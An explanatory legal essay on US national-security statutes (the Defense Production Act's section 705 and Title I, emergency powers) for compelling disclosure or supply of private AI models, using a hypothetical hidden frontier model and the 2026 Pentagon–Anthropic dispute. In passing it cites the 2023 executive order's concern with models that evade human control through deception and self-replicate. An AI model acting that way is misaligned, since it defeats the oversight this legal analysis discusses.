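# National-security powers to compel disclosure of, or seize, a private AI capability in the United States

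## What the government can demand, and the example of a hidden model

The president has powers over private companies that Congress wrote with factories, foreign assets and patents in mind, mostly in statutes passed between 1950 and 1977. Federal officials can use these powers to demand information from a company, require it to fill government orders first, block its dealings with foreigners or forbid it to publish an invention. Since 2023, two administrations have used or threatened to use several of them on AI developers, but lawyers disagree about how far the statutes cover AI models. All of these powers are hard to apply to a model that the government does not know exists.

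### Frontier models, weights and insiders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. To make one, a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model writes, programs and reasons well. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the design that fixes how the weights combine) and enough chips can run the model. The weights are very expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

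Only insiders can use a model between the end of its training and its release. An insider is anyone with privileged access to a developer's unreleased models, from the chief executive to a single engineer. Insiders test the model, often use it inside the company, and decide whether and when to release it to customers. No federal statute requires a developer to release a model.

Most of what happens in that interval is not the federal government's concern, because a firm that keeps next year's product quiet is keeping a trade secret. It becomes the government's concern when the unreleased model is much stronger than anything on sale and its strengths are dangerous. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the dangers that worry security officials: help for terrorists or hostile states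 seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large-scale persuasive misinformation, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Officials can buy access to a model on the market and test it for these dangers. A hidden capability is a model, or something a model can do, that its holder has disclosed to neither the government nor the public. To learn about one, officials must rely on the holder's word, and they can get even that only if they know to ask. Secrecy also means that software companies cannot repair flaws only the hidden model has found, and that counterintelligence officers cannot help guard model weights they do not suspect exist, which a foreign spy may find first.

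### Disclose, supply, withhold, surrender

An official who learns of such a model could want four different things from its holder, and public argument tends to run them together.

The mildest demand is a disclosure order, which legally requires the holder of a capability to report, testify or hand over records about it. The holder keeps the model and can go on using it. One example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of large models.

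A demand to supply goes further, because the government wants to use the model itself. One example is the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026, described in Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Officials knew what Anthropic had, and the dispute was over the terms on which they could use it.

A restriction order forbids the holder to release, share, export or publish the capability, but does not require the holder to hand anything over. In a surrender, or seizure, the government takes possession or control of the weights, the computers or the whole company. President Truman did this with the steel mills in 1952, before the Supreme Court stopped him.

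The differences matter because Congress has granted these powers separately and has taken some of them back. The clearest example is the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Korean War statute through which presidents direct industry for national defense. The original law included a power to requisition materials and property, which Congress let lapse in 1953, but the power to demand information survived (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). So the claim that a president can "use the DPA on an AI company" is true of only some demands. The reporting rules in Biden's order required reports without restricting anything. Critics who objected that the DPA concerns production and not restriction therefore made a similar mistake, and Bullock and colleagues judged their objection legally dubious.

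Model weights blur the line between compelling a company to supply something and seizing it, because weights can be copied. Unlike the owner of a seized steel mill, a company that hands over a copy of its weights still has the model. To take the model away from its holder, officials would have to ensure that every other copy was erased, which requires knowing how many there are. If a company meets a demand to supply by delivering the weights, instead of giving the government access through the company's own servers, officials get most of what a seizure would have given them.

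### Emergency powers and standing statutes

A president can use some of these powers only after declaring a national emergency. The important one for AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers transactions with a foreign interest. Another is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which might let a president seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers. Bullock and colleagues list only these two under emergency powers in their table of fifteen legal authorities for AI oversight.

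The National Emergencies Act of 1976, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency but does not define one. The president declares an emergency by proclamation, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. Before using any emergency power, the president must also name the statutes that he or his officials intend to use, either in the declaration or in a later published executive order. The president must then keep an index of significant orders, send those orders promptly to Congress (confidentially where appropriate) and report every six months on what the emergency has cost.

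An emergency ends if the president proclaims its end or Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it. It also ends on its anniversary unless the president has published a notice of continuation in the preceding ninety days. Presidents usually publish the notice. They renewed the emergency declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 every year for more than two decades, and the first IEEPA emergency, over the Iranian hostage crisis, has lasted more than forty years.

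Congress's check on emergency powers is weaker than it looks on paper. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, and the Act sets a fast track of fifteen days in committee and a floor vote within three days after that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both chambers have treated this as permission to vote, not a duty. Until 1985, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. It then replaced that with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who wants to continue an emergency can usually do so, although Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by statute in April 2023, three years after it began.

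The emergency declaration and the list of statutes are both public. Even if later orders are sent to Congress in confidence, an insider who reads the Federal Register is warned and has time to move the two-terabyte file that holds a hidden model. Ending an emergency leaves completed actions in place, so it would not by itself return weights that a company had already given up.

The government can use standing security statutes without declaring an emergency. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, even from a single firm. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can also review foreign investments for security risks without an emergency, and the government can issue secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which forbid a patent applicant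 to disclose the invention in the application. An official who suspects something and would rather not announce it would naturally start with these powers.

Most of the DPA, including Section 705, has an expiry date, which Congress has lately been extending a few months at a time. In December 2025, Congress moved it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then moved it to December 11, 2026, as part of a stopgap spending bill. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Foreign-investment review would continue during a lapse because Congress made it permanent. When the DPA expired in October 1990, Congress revived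 it ten months later and backdated the revival to the day of expiry, as Neenan and Nicastro note. An insider who ignored a disclosure order during a lapse would therefore run the risk that Congress would again revive the law retroactively.

### The need for a legal source, and the major questions doctrine

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the president's power to make any of these demands "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The Constitution gives presidents some authority of their own over foreign affairs and the armed forces, but that is a weak basis for giving orders to an American company at home in peacetime, so the argument is nearly always about the wording of a statute.

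Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear wording from Congress before they accept a claim of vast executive power. Even if a vague statute could literally cover what the president wants, judges will refuse to read it that way when the power is enormous. The Supreme Court used this kind of reasoning when it declined to read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules as permission to cancel $430 billion in student debt, or a workplace-safety law as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

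The latest test is the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed worldwide tariffs under IEEPA, relying on the words "regulate" and "importation", which appear sixteen words apart in the statute. Six justices held the tariffs unlawful, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett invoked the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

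That count is fair, but it may understate the trouble a president would have defending an AI order. Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to the doctrine. Only three justices signed that passage, but it repeated a point that a majority had already accepted in the 2023 student-debt case. The government has more room to argue when foreign affairs are involved. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign-affairs statutes from the doctrine, and Roberts answered them only on tariffs, leaving aside other powers that touch foreign relations. A president defending an order about a dangerous model would surely say it addressed a foreign threat. Three justices would apply the doctrine to at least some such claims, three would not, and three would rather just read the statute.

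Much then depends on how much power the president claims. A subpoena for one company's test records is a modest claim under a provision that expressly mentions subpoenas and information. A licensing system for all frontier models under the same provision would be a much larger claim. Bullock and colleagues asked whether existing statutes could support comprehensive federal control over the development and spread of such models, and their short answer was "no". Government lawyers therefore have reason to keep an order narrow, and the company's lawyers have reason to ask what else the president could do if the court accepted the government's reading.

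### One hidden model, three versions

How far each power reaches depends on the specific facts, so this section uses a hypothetical case. An American company has trained a model far more capable than any that has been released. The model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and in a day it can do research that would take a skilled team a month. Nobody has filed a patent application on any part of it, and no government official knows it exists.

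In version A, the company's leaders are hiding the model. About forty people know about it: the chief executive, two other directors and a research team under strict confidentiality agreements. The weights are stored in the company's own data center in Oregon, with a backup in Ohio. Staff use the model to write code and design its successor, and the chief executive consults it before negotiating with rivals. All the shareholders are American. The company sells an older model, which it describes as its best, to the public and to federal agencies. It has the usual chip purchase records, electricity bills, training logs and board minutes, and a disclosure order addressed to the company would reach people who know about the hidden model.

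In version B it would not. Two engineers saw the results of a training run first, logged the run as a failure, and copied the weights to servers they rent from an American cloud provider in the name of a small consulting firm. The company later deleted the "failed" run on its normal schedule, so the engineers have the only copy. They use the model at night to trade shares and are privately collecting software flaws that they have not yet exploited. Their chief executive could sincerely testify under oath that the company has no such model. The company is also a victim, with legal claims against the two engineers if it ever finds out.

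Version C begins like version A, but the chief executive and five researchers have since left to start a new firm in Delaware, which bought the weights from the old company in a private sale. An investment fund belonging to a foreign government owns 20 percent of the new firm and appoints one of its five directors. Perhaps a dozen people know about the model, including that director. The weights are in a leased data center in Texas, where the firm uses them to design drugs and to test the network defenses of the fund's other companies abroad. The firm has not notified any federal agency of the investment. The fund has asked for a copy of the weights to run in its own country, but the firm has not yet sent one.

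## The 2023 order that made AI developers report to the government

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, security and safety tests. The requirement covered unreleased models and did not depend on any suspicion of wrongdoing. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for legal authority. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, before any court had ruled on it. The DPA itself did not change, and another president could use it for the same purpose.

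### What remains of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 with seven titles. Four of them, on requisitioning, wage and price controls, labor disputes and credit, had lapsed by mid-1953, and Congress repealed them in 2009. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to build up industrial capacity. Title VII contains the Act's definitions, the power to collect information, foreign-investment review, and a defense against antitrust suits for companies that cooperate under a plan the president has approved.

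Most of these powers exist to serve "national defense", a term that Congress has broadened considerably since the Korean War. The Act's definition now covers military and energy production, military aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Congress added disaster preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes "cyber-based" systems, in 2003. The definition would easily cover officials' concerns about a model that can break into a power grid's control systems.

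Critics of the Act object to this breadth. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Grabow mainly criticizes subsidies for favored industries, but the same definition governs what officials may ask a company to reveal.

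### Who must answer under section 705

Section 705 of the Act lets the president collect information from "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and state and local governments. A subpoena can therefore go to an individual engineer as well as to the company that employs her. The president can require a person to give information, submit reports, keep records or testify under oath, and can inspect the person's books, "premises or property". He may do this as far as he thinks it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Congress also specified that the power extends to studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

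Before officials use the power, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Nobody in government has data on a hidden model, so the second condition would be met. The scope requirement rules out a letter asking a company to reveal anything the government might find interesting, but officials do not have to suspect the company of anything.

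If a person ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and anyone who disobeys the court is in contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. However, general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization for an offense of this grade, unless Congress has expressly exempted the offense, which it has not done here. Even the larger fine would be trivial for a developer that spends billions on chips. Its executives would worry more about prison, contempt fines that a judge can impose for each day of noncompliance, and perjury charges if they lie under oath.

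People who answer get some protection. Officials may not publish information that a person has asked them to keep confidential unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who leaks such information commits a crime. Witnesses may bring a lawyer. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages for complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later strikes the order down. A researcher who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement could therefore answer a subpoena without owing her employer damages.

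It is less clear whether officials could use section 705 to get the weights themselves. Weights are a file, and a file is arguably a record, so a government lawyer could list them in a subpoena for documents. The company would reply that section 705 is for gathering information, and that the requisition power ended long ago. It could add that officials can learn what a model does by testing it on the company's own machines. The company's argument seems stronger, because a copy of the weights is a working model and not just information about one.

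### What developers had to report

Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for customers.

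As Bullock and colleagues recount, the duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, and it ran "on an ongoing basis". A company had to report:

- how it was training the model, and how it protected the training from interference;
- who owned and held the weights, and how it guarded them;
- how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

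Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the last item meant any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events or self-replication. The order required companies to report such results but did not require them to run the tests, so a company that preferred not to know what its model could do had less to report. (A separate part of the order, on the foreign customers of American cloud providers, rested on emergency economic powers.)

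Commerce was supposed to set and update the technical conditions that determined which models had to be reported. Until it did, the order used computing thresholds. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total power. A cluster counted as large if its machines sat in one data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

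At full speed, a cluster at that limit would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training is slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. With 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes nearly four months. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market was known to have used that much computation in training. He had set the threshold just above what the most advanced models had used, so that it would cover the next generation.

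Commerce began with a survey. On January 26, 2024, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo told an audience at the Hoover Institution that the department was using the DPA to survey companies, requiring them to report "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety results. Three days later, official accounts announced that the requirement was in effect. The department did not publish the questions or the companies' names, and it had issued no public notice or proposed rule on the subject as of July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues wrote.

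### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and industry surveys, issued the proposed rule on September 11, 2024. BIS described the January survey as a pilot and proposed a permanent system in which developers would report every quarter.

BIS kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. Biden's order had required companies to report on models. The proposal extended that duty to any "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. Even an individual working alone would have had to report a training run of that size.

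Anyone carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planning to do so within six months, had to notify BIS. BIS would then send questions on the same subjects as the order and on any other matters of safety, reliability or national security, and the person would have thirty days to answer. For the seven quarters after a notification, anyone with nothing new to report had to confirm that.

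Advance notice of a training run is valuable to a government worried about hidden models, because an insider can copy the weights in an afternoon once the run has finished, whereas a planned run still involves only chip orders and electricity contracts. But the plan itself exists mostly in people's heads and a few internal documents, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting a run could claim until the day it began that no decision had been made.

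BIS thought no more than fifteen companies exceeded the proposed rule's thresholds. The comment period closed in October 2024, and BIS never issued a final version. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the proposal. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI.

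### Whether the Act could support the order

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists attacked the order's use of the DPA from the start, and twenty states, led by Utah, filed comments against it. No one had sued by July 2024, and once Trump revoked the order there was nothing left to sue over, so the arguments exist only in commentary.

The text of section 705 does not require a national emergency, as Bullock and colleagues point out in reply to the objection that AI did not amount to one. They think the information must at most be relevant to national defense as the Act defines it, and federal agencies had already put advanced AI and AI safety on an official list of technologies that matter to national security.

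Bullock and colleagues respond to the complaint that the Act is about production by arguing that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as injection molding is. They cite a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport plane that devoted more than ten pages to suppliers' spending on physical and digital security.

The C-17 comparison fits some of the order's questions better than others. Officials asked the aircraft's suppliers about security because the Air Force needs the plane and someone might steal the designs or sabotage the parts. That reasoning applies fairly well to the order's questions about guarding weights. It applies less well to questions about whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because that danger comes from the product itself, and the government was not buying it. A company's lawyer would ask which part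 of the Act Commerce was administering when it asked these questions, since it had placed no priority orders for AI models and was not subsidizing any. The government would have to answer that national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that officials cannot judge what American industry contributes to either without knowing what its models do. That answer is respectable, but it depends on the broad definition that Grabow complains about.

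The objection from past practice is harder to dismiss. BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, each for a specific study. It surveyed the American AI sector this way in 1994. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organizations in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) to find out what is holding the technology back. The order's duty to report indefinitely differs from these surveys, and Bullock and colleagues, who defend the order on other points, call it unusual.

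When President George H. W. Bush signed the Act's reauthorization in October 1992, he said in a statement that collecting industrial data from companies under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". A signing statement does not bind later presidents or the courts, but this one shows that a Republican president with no general hostility to defense programs thought even the ordinary surveys went too far. A judge who doubted a much larger program could quote him.

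The statute's text weighs against this history. Congress let the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records", and a duty to keep records is inherently continuing. A court would probably have upheld the January 2024 survey, which went to a limited number of companies and asked for information that the statute plainly mentions. The quarterly system was legally riskier because it was permanent, applied to individuals and reached people who had not yet done anything, though it stopped well short of a licensing system.

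### Section 705 today, and the bill to renew it

Section 705 is in force as of December 5, 2026, six days before the Act is due to expire. Congress has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025.

A lapse would weaken section 705 less than most of the Act. The section lets the president obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company could argue that this power ends with the rest of the Act, because the general expiry clause, section 717, makes no exception for section 705. But that reading would make the two extra years meaningless, and judges try to avoid such readings. The company would have a stronger argument that officials may demand information only to enforce or administer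 the Act, and that a lapse leaves little to administer beyond old orders and past violations. That would make a new survey of AI developers legally doubtful, but a subpoena about a violation from before the lapse would have a firm legal basis, because section 706 preserves such cases. An insider who plans to wait out a lapse therefore faces a risk from section 705 as well as the risk that Congress will backdate a renewal, as it tends to do.

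In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service reports that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate as of mid-August. For most of the DPA's users, the bill is about money and minerals, but it would also change section 705 in two ways.

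The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to answer and for leaks by officials. General sentencing law already allows fines that high for individuals. The bill would also forbid the president to use the power to obtain sensitive personal information, defined as anything whose loss or disclosure could cause "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". Training logs and test scores would usually fall outside that definition, but the names and payment details behind a rented server might be covered, and the lawyer for an engineer who wanted to withhold them would certainly cite the clause.

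The bill would not revive the reporting duty. Its only provision directly about AI would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, which would cover AI along with biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors and other fields. The bill would also add public health to the definition of national defense and limit Title I's power over contracts to declared emergencies and disasters. The government could still use section 705 without such a declaration.

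### A threshold that the frontier slipped under

If a president reissued the 2023 order word for word, it would now miss many of the models it was written to cover. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability.

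If improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a developer needs one twenty-seventh of the original amount after three years. An ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would then take about 4 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Developers with the best unpublished methods benefit most from this, and they are also the most likely to have a model worth hiding.

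Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. An official relying on outside estimates might have concluded that Anthropic was breaking a 10^26 rule when it owed no report, or overlooked another company that did owe one.

Commerce could lower the threshold for training runs, as the order provided for it to do from time to time. At 10^25 or 10^24 operations, the rule would cover more frontier models but also a growing number of ordinary ones, and Commerce would have to keep lowering the threshold. Commerce could instead require reports on any model that passes certain tests, such as breaking into a defended network unaided. Such tests are closer to what officials care about, but a developer wouldn't know it had to report until it ran them, and it could hide a model by not running them. Outsiders can at least check the number of operations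 against chip purchases and electricity bills. The threshold for clusters has held up better for the same reason. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a leading developer is likely to own a reportable cluster even if none of its training runs is reportable. BIS could use cluster reports to identify which developers to question, but the reports wouldn't show what those developers had built.

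### Section 705 and the three hidden models

Section 705 works best in version A, where the company's leaders are hiding the model. Without suspecting anyone, officials can send every large buyer of AI chips the same survey, state that its purpose is to assess what American industry can do for cyber defense, and ask for a list of all models trained in the past two years. The result would depend on the wording. If BIS asked about models on sale, or about runs above 10^26 operations, the chief executive might be able to answer truthfully without revealing the model. If it asked about every model "whether or not released", with its test results and the location of its weights, the company would have to disclose the model, refuse openly or lie. If it lied, some forty people would know, and officials could subpoena any of them individually. The confidentiality agreements would give the company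 no claim for damages against those who answered.

In version B, the company would answer the same survey sincerely but falsely, because it believes the run failed and has deleted it. Section 705 legally covers the two engineers, their consulting firm and the cloud provider that rents them servers, because all of them are "persons" under the Act. But the government would first have to know who they are, and the engineers could then invoke their constitutional right against self-incrimination. Section 705 also includes an unused power to require records, which would have helped. If a regulation had made developers keep the logs of every large training run, including failures, the company could not have deleted this one on its normal schedule. The 2024 proposal would also have helped if the run was large enough, because it counted operations rather than results. BIS would have received notice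 of a very expensive run that apparently produced nothing, and could have asked why.

In version C the new firm bought its model rather than training one. It leases space in a data center and may have no cluster large enough to report. Under the 2024 proposal it would probably not have had to notify the government, although the company that sold the weights would have, if its training run was large enough, and could then have faced questions about who held them. Officials who had heard of the sale could still use a section 705 subpoena to question the seller, the chief executive and the five researchers, who are all within reach of American courts. The foreign government's director might be harder to reach if he stays abroad. But section 705 only lets officials get information. They could not use it to stop the firm from sending the fund its copy of the weights, and their questions might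 prompt the firm to send it sooner.

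## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to compel Anthropic to supply its model

Section 705 lets officials obtain information about a model but not use it. To compel an unwilling company to supply its model, the government would have to use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which gives the president power over orders and supplies. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on the military's classified networks. He never carried out the threat, and no court has ruled on whether he could have.

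### The ultimatum

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon originally accepted those limits, but in January 2026 Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

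Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to allow unrestricted use of its model. If it refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply-chain risk", which would make military contractors cut ties with it, or might invoke the DPA.

Reports differed on what a DPA order would have required. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software whether or not Anthropic agreed. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* quoted an Axios report that the Pentagon would force the company "to tailor its model to the military's needs", which sounds more like retraining. The Hill (2026) reported that on Thursday the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, made the narrower demand, asking Anthropic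 to allow "all lawful purposes". He said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

Amodei refused the same day, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". A promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him because, he wrote, the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them.

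On Friday, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic later challenged in court. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Neither man invoked the DPA, although Trump warned that he might use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply".

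### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I's main provision, section 101(a), contains three powers, which the government has used to very different degrees.

The president can require that contracts he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". To do this, an official puts a rating on the order. A DX rating, for the most urgent programs, outranks a DO rating, and both outrank ordinary commercial business. A supplier can pass the rating on to its own subcontractors. According to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the Pentagon alone rates about 300,000 contracts a year (*A DPA for the 21st Century*, 2021). Other agencies use ratings too, for example to get bottled water and temporary housing to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Applied to Claude, a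 rating would put the military's requests ahead of everyone else's. Nobody seriously disputes that power, but the Pentagon's complaint was not about having to wait behind other customers.

The president can also require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it, "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Uses of this power on unwilling companies are hard to count, because a company that accepts a rated order without protest looks like a willing seller. Baker found that officials and companies settled such questions case by case during the COVID-19 pandemic. General Motors and Ford, for instance, which do not normally make ventilators, worked with companies that do.

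The third power, allocation, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. In 2021, Baker could find only one apparent use since then, the standby designation of civilian aircraft for military service. Rozenshtein also counts the Trump and Biden administrations' redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic. Baker describes the wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching", and suspects that its breadth makes presidents hesitate to use the power.

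Congress put one limit on these powers. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. An order that only gave the military access to Claude would probably not require those findings, since Anthropic's other customers could still buy it.

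Hegseth would also have needed help from the Commerce Department. In a 2012 executive order, President Obama divided the Title I powers among six cabinet secretaries. Food, energy, health resources, civil transport and water went to other departments, and Commerce got nearly everything else, which would include AI services. Commerce lets the Pentagon place rated orders on its own but keeps the power to overrule a supplier's refusal.

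### When a company may refuse

Commerce's regulations normally require a company to accept a rated order, but 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c) lists exceptions, three of which matter for AI. A company may refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years.

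All three exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Anthropic could have cited them to refuse Hegseth, but the Commerce Secretary could have overridden them. In that case, the company would have had to argue that the statute itself did not authorize the order.

Baker thinks the statute can be read either way. It refers to performance "under" contracts, which suggests existing contracts, but also to "acceptance", which would mean little if the company had already agreed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read it broadly, as requiring companies to accept new contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress wanted that result, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law". A company's lawyers could make a similar argument under the major questions doctrine. There is little case law to settle the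 matter, because most leading decisions on the Act date from the 1950s.

### Claude without the contract limits

If the Pentagon demanded Claude with the two limits removed from the contract, its lawyers would say it was ordering a product that Anthropic already sells, since the weights and the model's abilities would be the same. The Pentagon could place a rated order and ask Commerce to set aside Anthropic's usual terms of sale. Or it could rely on allocation and argue that the president's "conditions" may include an exemption from a supplier's usage policy.

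Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. Amodei wrote that the company's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two disputed uses. But *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, describes a version called Claude Gov with fewer restrictions than the civilian one, and a government addendum that permitted uses forbidden to other customers. The government could argue that terms that vary by customer are not "regularly established". Anthropic could reply that it had kept these two limits through all the other changes.

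The phrase "for the purpose of assuring such priority" also supports the company's position. It suggests that the president may force a company to accept a contract only to keep defense work from waiting behind other work. The Pentagon already had Claude and disliked the terms.

The allocation power has no such phrase, and Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favors the government. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 survey of AI authorities, who said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt quoted by Grantham-Philips, was more confident that the government would lose. He said nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service.

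The lack of precedent is weak evidence, since the government has hardly used its allocation power. The ordinary meaning of "allocate", to divide a limited supply among those who want it, may matter more. A judge could hold that the president's conditions must serve that purpose, for example by fixing quantities, dates or recipients. Anthropic had no shortage of Claude to sell to the military, so on that reading it would have a slightly better case than the government. But the text is broad enough that a deferential judge could easily rule for the government.

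Even a complete legal victory might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a new contract does not change that training. If Claude still refused a task the new contract allowed, the Pentagon would have had to ask for a different model.

### A retrained Claude

A demand for retraining is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues explain that developers build safety into a model during training, so removing it "produces a fundamentally different system" that may behave unpredictably when lives depend on it. Anthropic could therefore refuse on the ground that a retrained Claude is an item it does not supply. If Commerce overruled that refusal, the company could use Baker's argument that Congress never clearly required anyone to make a new product.

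The Act's text gives the government some support. As Rozenshtein notes, its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and the government could describe retraining as that kind of service. Claude Gov also helps the government's case. Anthropic had already fine-tuned a model (given a finished model further training) for national security customers, so it could not easily say that it never performs such a service. It could say only that it had never fine-tuned a model to remove these particular safeguards.

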